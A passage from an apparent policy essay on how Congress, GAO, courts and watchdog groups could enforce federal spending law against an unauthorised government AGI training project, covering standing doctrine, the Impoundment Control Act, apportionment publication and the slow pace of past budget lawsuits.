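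But Amazon complained that the competition had been unfair, and a court can rule on that without deciding whether Congress allowed the spending. The Pentagon also makes many technology deals through flexible agreements that are harder to protest. A rival that hopes to win federal work might also prefer not to object.

People can enforce a rider when officials use the forbidden money against them. The marijuana growers who won in 2016 could enforce one because the Justice Department was spending the money to prosecute them. Likewise, if prosecutors used an AI system that Congress had refused to fund, a defendant might persuade a judge to stop the case, but only after the government had built the system and started using it. A company that the government forced to take part in the project could sue earlier.

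### Suits by the House or Senate

The House has sued twice over spending that it said Congress had not approved. In 2014 a Republican House challenged the Obama administration's payments to health insurers to lower costs for poorer patients. Judge Rosemary Collyer let that challenge proceed because the House said the administration was spending money without an appropriation. She dismissed a separate claim about a delayed rule for employers, which she regarded as an ordinary dispute over how to carry out a law. In May 2016 she ruled that the payments were unlawful but let them continue during an appeal. The Trump administration stopped them in October 2017, and the parties settled before the appeals court could decide.

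In April 2019 the Democratic House sued over spending on the border wall. A trial judge dismissed the case, but in September 2020 a D.C. Circuit panel revived the House's constitutional claim. The panel compared the Treasury to a lock that needs two keys, one held by each chamber, and said the president had in effect taken the House's key. The comparison describes the injury well, since a single chamber can block an appropriation and loses that power if the president spends anyway. But the Supreme Court vacated the decision in 2021, after Biden had stopped construction of the wall, so it is not binding precedent.

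A president could also cite a 2019 Supreme Court decision that one chamber of Virginia's legislature could not defend a state law on its own. He could use Henderson's foreign-aid ruling too, though that case was about refusing to spend. According to the statement in the D.C. Circuit, her reasoning would let the government turn a constitutional claim into a statutory one just by pointing to some statute. The wall decision let the House sue only over its constitutional claim, so if the Pentagon said that its transfer authority covered the AGI money, the House might have a recognized injury but no claim it could bring.

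Individual members of Congress have almost no chance of enforcing spending law in court. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members who had voted against the Line Item Veto Act lacked standing to challenge it. The Court reasoned that they had lost a vote and that any harm to Congress's power fell on the institution. A senator who thinks an AGI project is illegal therefore has to persuade the Senate to sue.

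Authorizing a lawsuit is much easier than passing a law, because a House majority can do it without the Senate's agreement or the president's signature. From January the Democratic House could sue over unlawful AGI spending even if it could not override a veto.

### The Comptroller General

The Impoundment Control Act expressly lets the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, sue when the executive branch withholds money that it must release. The Comptroller General first has to notify Congress and wait 25 days, not counting long recesses. In 2026 Trump sent his pocket rescission five days before the money expired, so the 25 days could not have ended in time. GAO has used the power once, in 1975, over housing money that the Ford administration then released. The Act gives GAO no similar power over money spent unlawfully. GAO could therefore sue if the president withheld an AGI project's safety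 budget, but not if he paid for a forbidden training run.

The Supreme Court's 2025 order made GAO's power to sue more important because it suggested that GAO might be the only party left that could bring these cases. But GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro's 15-year term ended in December 2025. Susan Collins said the acting head was "wary of suing the administration without direct congressional approval", according to an October Politico report that fedbudgetguy relayed. GAO did not sue even though it had just found that the White House had unlawfully withheld more than $1 billion for education and health research.

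GAO has reason to be cautious about suing. In 2025 House Republicans advanced a bill that would have cut its funding by about $500 million and barred it from suing under the Act, Roll Call reported. GAO might also lose in court. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that officials appointed by Congress could not sue to enforce election law, because enforcing the law is the executive's job. In 1986 it held that the Comptroller General cannot carry out laws, because Congress can remove him. GAO would reasonably answer that it is defending Congress's power over money, not enforcing rules against the public. But if it lost, it could no longer even threaten to sue.

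The president nominates the Comptroller General after a commission of congressional leaders suggests names, and the Senate confirms the nominee. In October the White House floated Eric Ueland, the deputy director of OMB, for the job. He would be unlikely to sue OMB, and his term could last until the 2040s. In September, more than a dozen groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Public Citizen, asked Congress to make the appointment itself, according to Roll Call.

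Having Congress appoint the Comptroller General would stop a president from choosing his own auditor, but it would make the constitutional problem worse. The appointee would more closely resemble the election officials whom the Supreme Court barred in 1976 from suing to enforce the law. Congress could reduce the risk by letting GAO investigate and giving the House and Senate an express right to sue on its findings.

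### Publishing apportionments

Plaintiffs have had more success with the law that requires OMB to publish its apportionments. Congress required publication in 2022, after the first Trump administration used apportionments to hold back aid to Ukraine. OMB took the public database down in March 2025, and Vought said publication inhibited internal discussion and could endanger national security. Two watchdog groups sued. In July 2025 a federal judge ordered OMB to restore the database, the appeals court refused to suspend the order, and OMB resumed posting in August.

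The watchdogs could sue because they used this information in their work and the 2022 law specifically requires OMB to publish it. Richardson had no statute like that for the CIA's accounts. Congress can therefore enable outside groups to sue by requiring agencies to publish specific information. If it required the Energy Department to publish each month how much computing an AGI project had bought and from which accounts, a watchdog that tracked the spending could probably sue if the department failed to publish a report.

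Getting OMB to publish spending information can take more than one court ruling. Brendan Boyle complained in December 2025 that OMB was posting only part of what the law required, and the court found OMB in violation again the next month. In May 2026, DeLauro and Murray were still asking an appeals court to uphold the requirement, fedbudgetguy notes. A secret AGI project would also avoid most of this disclosure, because the public posting requirement does not cover classified documents.

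### Bagenstos on courts and Congress

The law professor Samuel Bagenstos explains in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* why courts have so little to do with spending. Judges could stay out because Congress had a better remedy. If an agency ignored the appropriations committees one year, it risked a smaller budget or a new rider the next, so its lawyers had good reason to follow the rules before anyone sued. Congress could also write broad appropriations because it could soon correct any abuse.

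Bagenstos argues that this arrangement is now breaking down. The second Trump administration has withheld money on a large scale and sidelined officials who might object, and Congress has mostly passed new spending laws and hoped the administration would follow them. Bagenstos was OMB's general counsel under President Biden, so he is not a neutral observer, but the muted response to the Pentagon's payroll spending in 2025 supports his point about Congress.

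Bagenstos still doubts that courts can be relied on to enforce spending law. Many spending disputes have no proper plaintiff, and judges prefer clear rules, while budget disputes often depend on matters of degree. An agency that dismisses a tenth of its staff can still spend its budget properly and one that dismisses nearly everyone can't, but judges have no rule for where to draw the line. He wants Congress to use stronger tools, such as funding the government for only a couple of months at a time or withholding the salaries of officials who impound money. He makes an exception for grant recipients, who he thinks should be able to get quick relief without going to the Court of Federal Claims.

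One reply is that Congress will not use those tools when the president's party controls it, which is when a president is most likely to ignore spending law. Republicans held both chambers when the aid groups got nearly $2 billion for finished work through a lawsuit and when the watchdogs got the apportionment database back. Another law professor, Gillian Metzger, has tentatively argued that courts should enforce the limits in spending acts and make it easier for Congress to sue. Her approach would matter most for an AGI project, because the House may be the only plaintiff with a clear injury.

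But the House can sue only if a majority is willing to. Bagenstos is right that courts cannot replace a Congress unwilling to defend its own power, though they could help a House that is willing but lacks the votes to override a veto.

### Lawsuits and the pace of a fast project

Most of these cases took longer than an AGI training run might.

| Dispute | Began | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Steel mill seizure | April 1952 | Supreme Court ruled after 55 days |
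| House suit over health subsidies | November 2014 | Trial court ruled after nearly 18 months, and payments continued for 17 more |
| House suit over the border wall | April 2019 | Appeals court allowed the suit after nearly 18 months |
| Foreign-aid freeze | January 2025 | Supreme Court suspended the $4 billion order after eight months |
| States' suit over a general funding freeze | January 2025 | Still in the trial court after 21 months |

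The last case concerns an OMB directive that the administration withdrew within days. On 30 October 2026, 23 states and the District of Columbia were still asking a Rhode Island court to keep a permanent injunction available (Setty 2026, *States Say Trump Can't Limit Funding Freeze Injunction*).

Suppose the Pentagon starts a forbidden training run that will take four months on rented chips. At the pace of its last two suits, the House would still be arguing over its right to sue 16 months later, enough time for four such runs. Even if the Pentagon had to build a data centre first, the courts might not have much longer. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days.

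The House would therefore need a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the work while the case continues. Judges can rule on one quickly. In the wall case the trial judge took two months to refuse one, and judges can move faster when the injury is obvious, as it was for the steel companies in 1952. But the Supreme Court can suspend an injunction, and a few months' suspension might give the Pentagon enough time to finish the training run. A judge could then forbid officials to use the model or order them to delete it, but they could have copied it by then, and no ruling could remove what they had learned from training it.

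Congress could save some of this time by writing a right to sue into the law that first funds the project. The law could let either chamber sue over a breach, send the case to a special panel of judges with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, and stop all spending on training until the panel ruled. A president would resist the stop on spending, because a hostile House could halt his project for weeks just by filing a suit, but he would be most likely to accept it before the project had any money.
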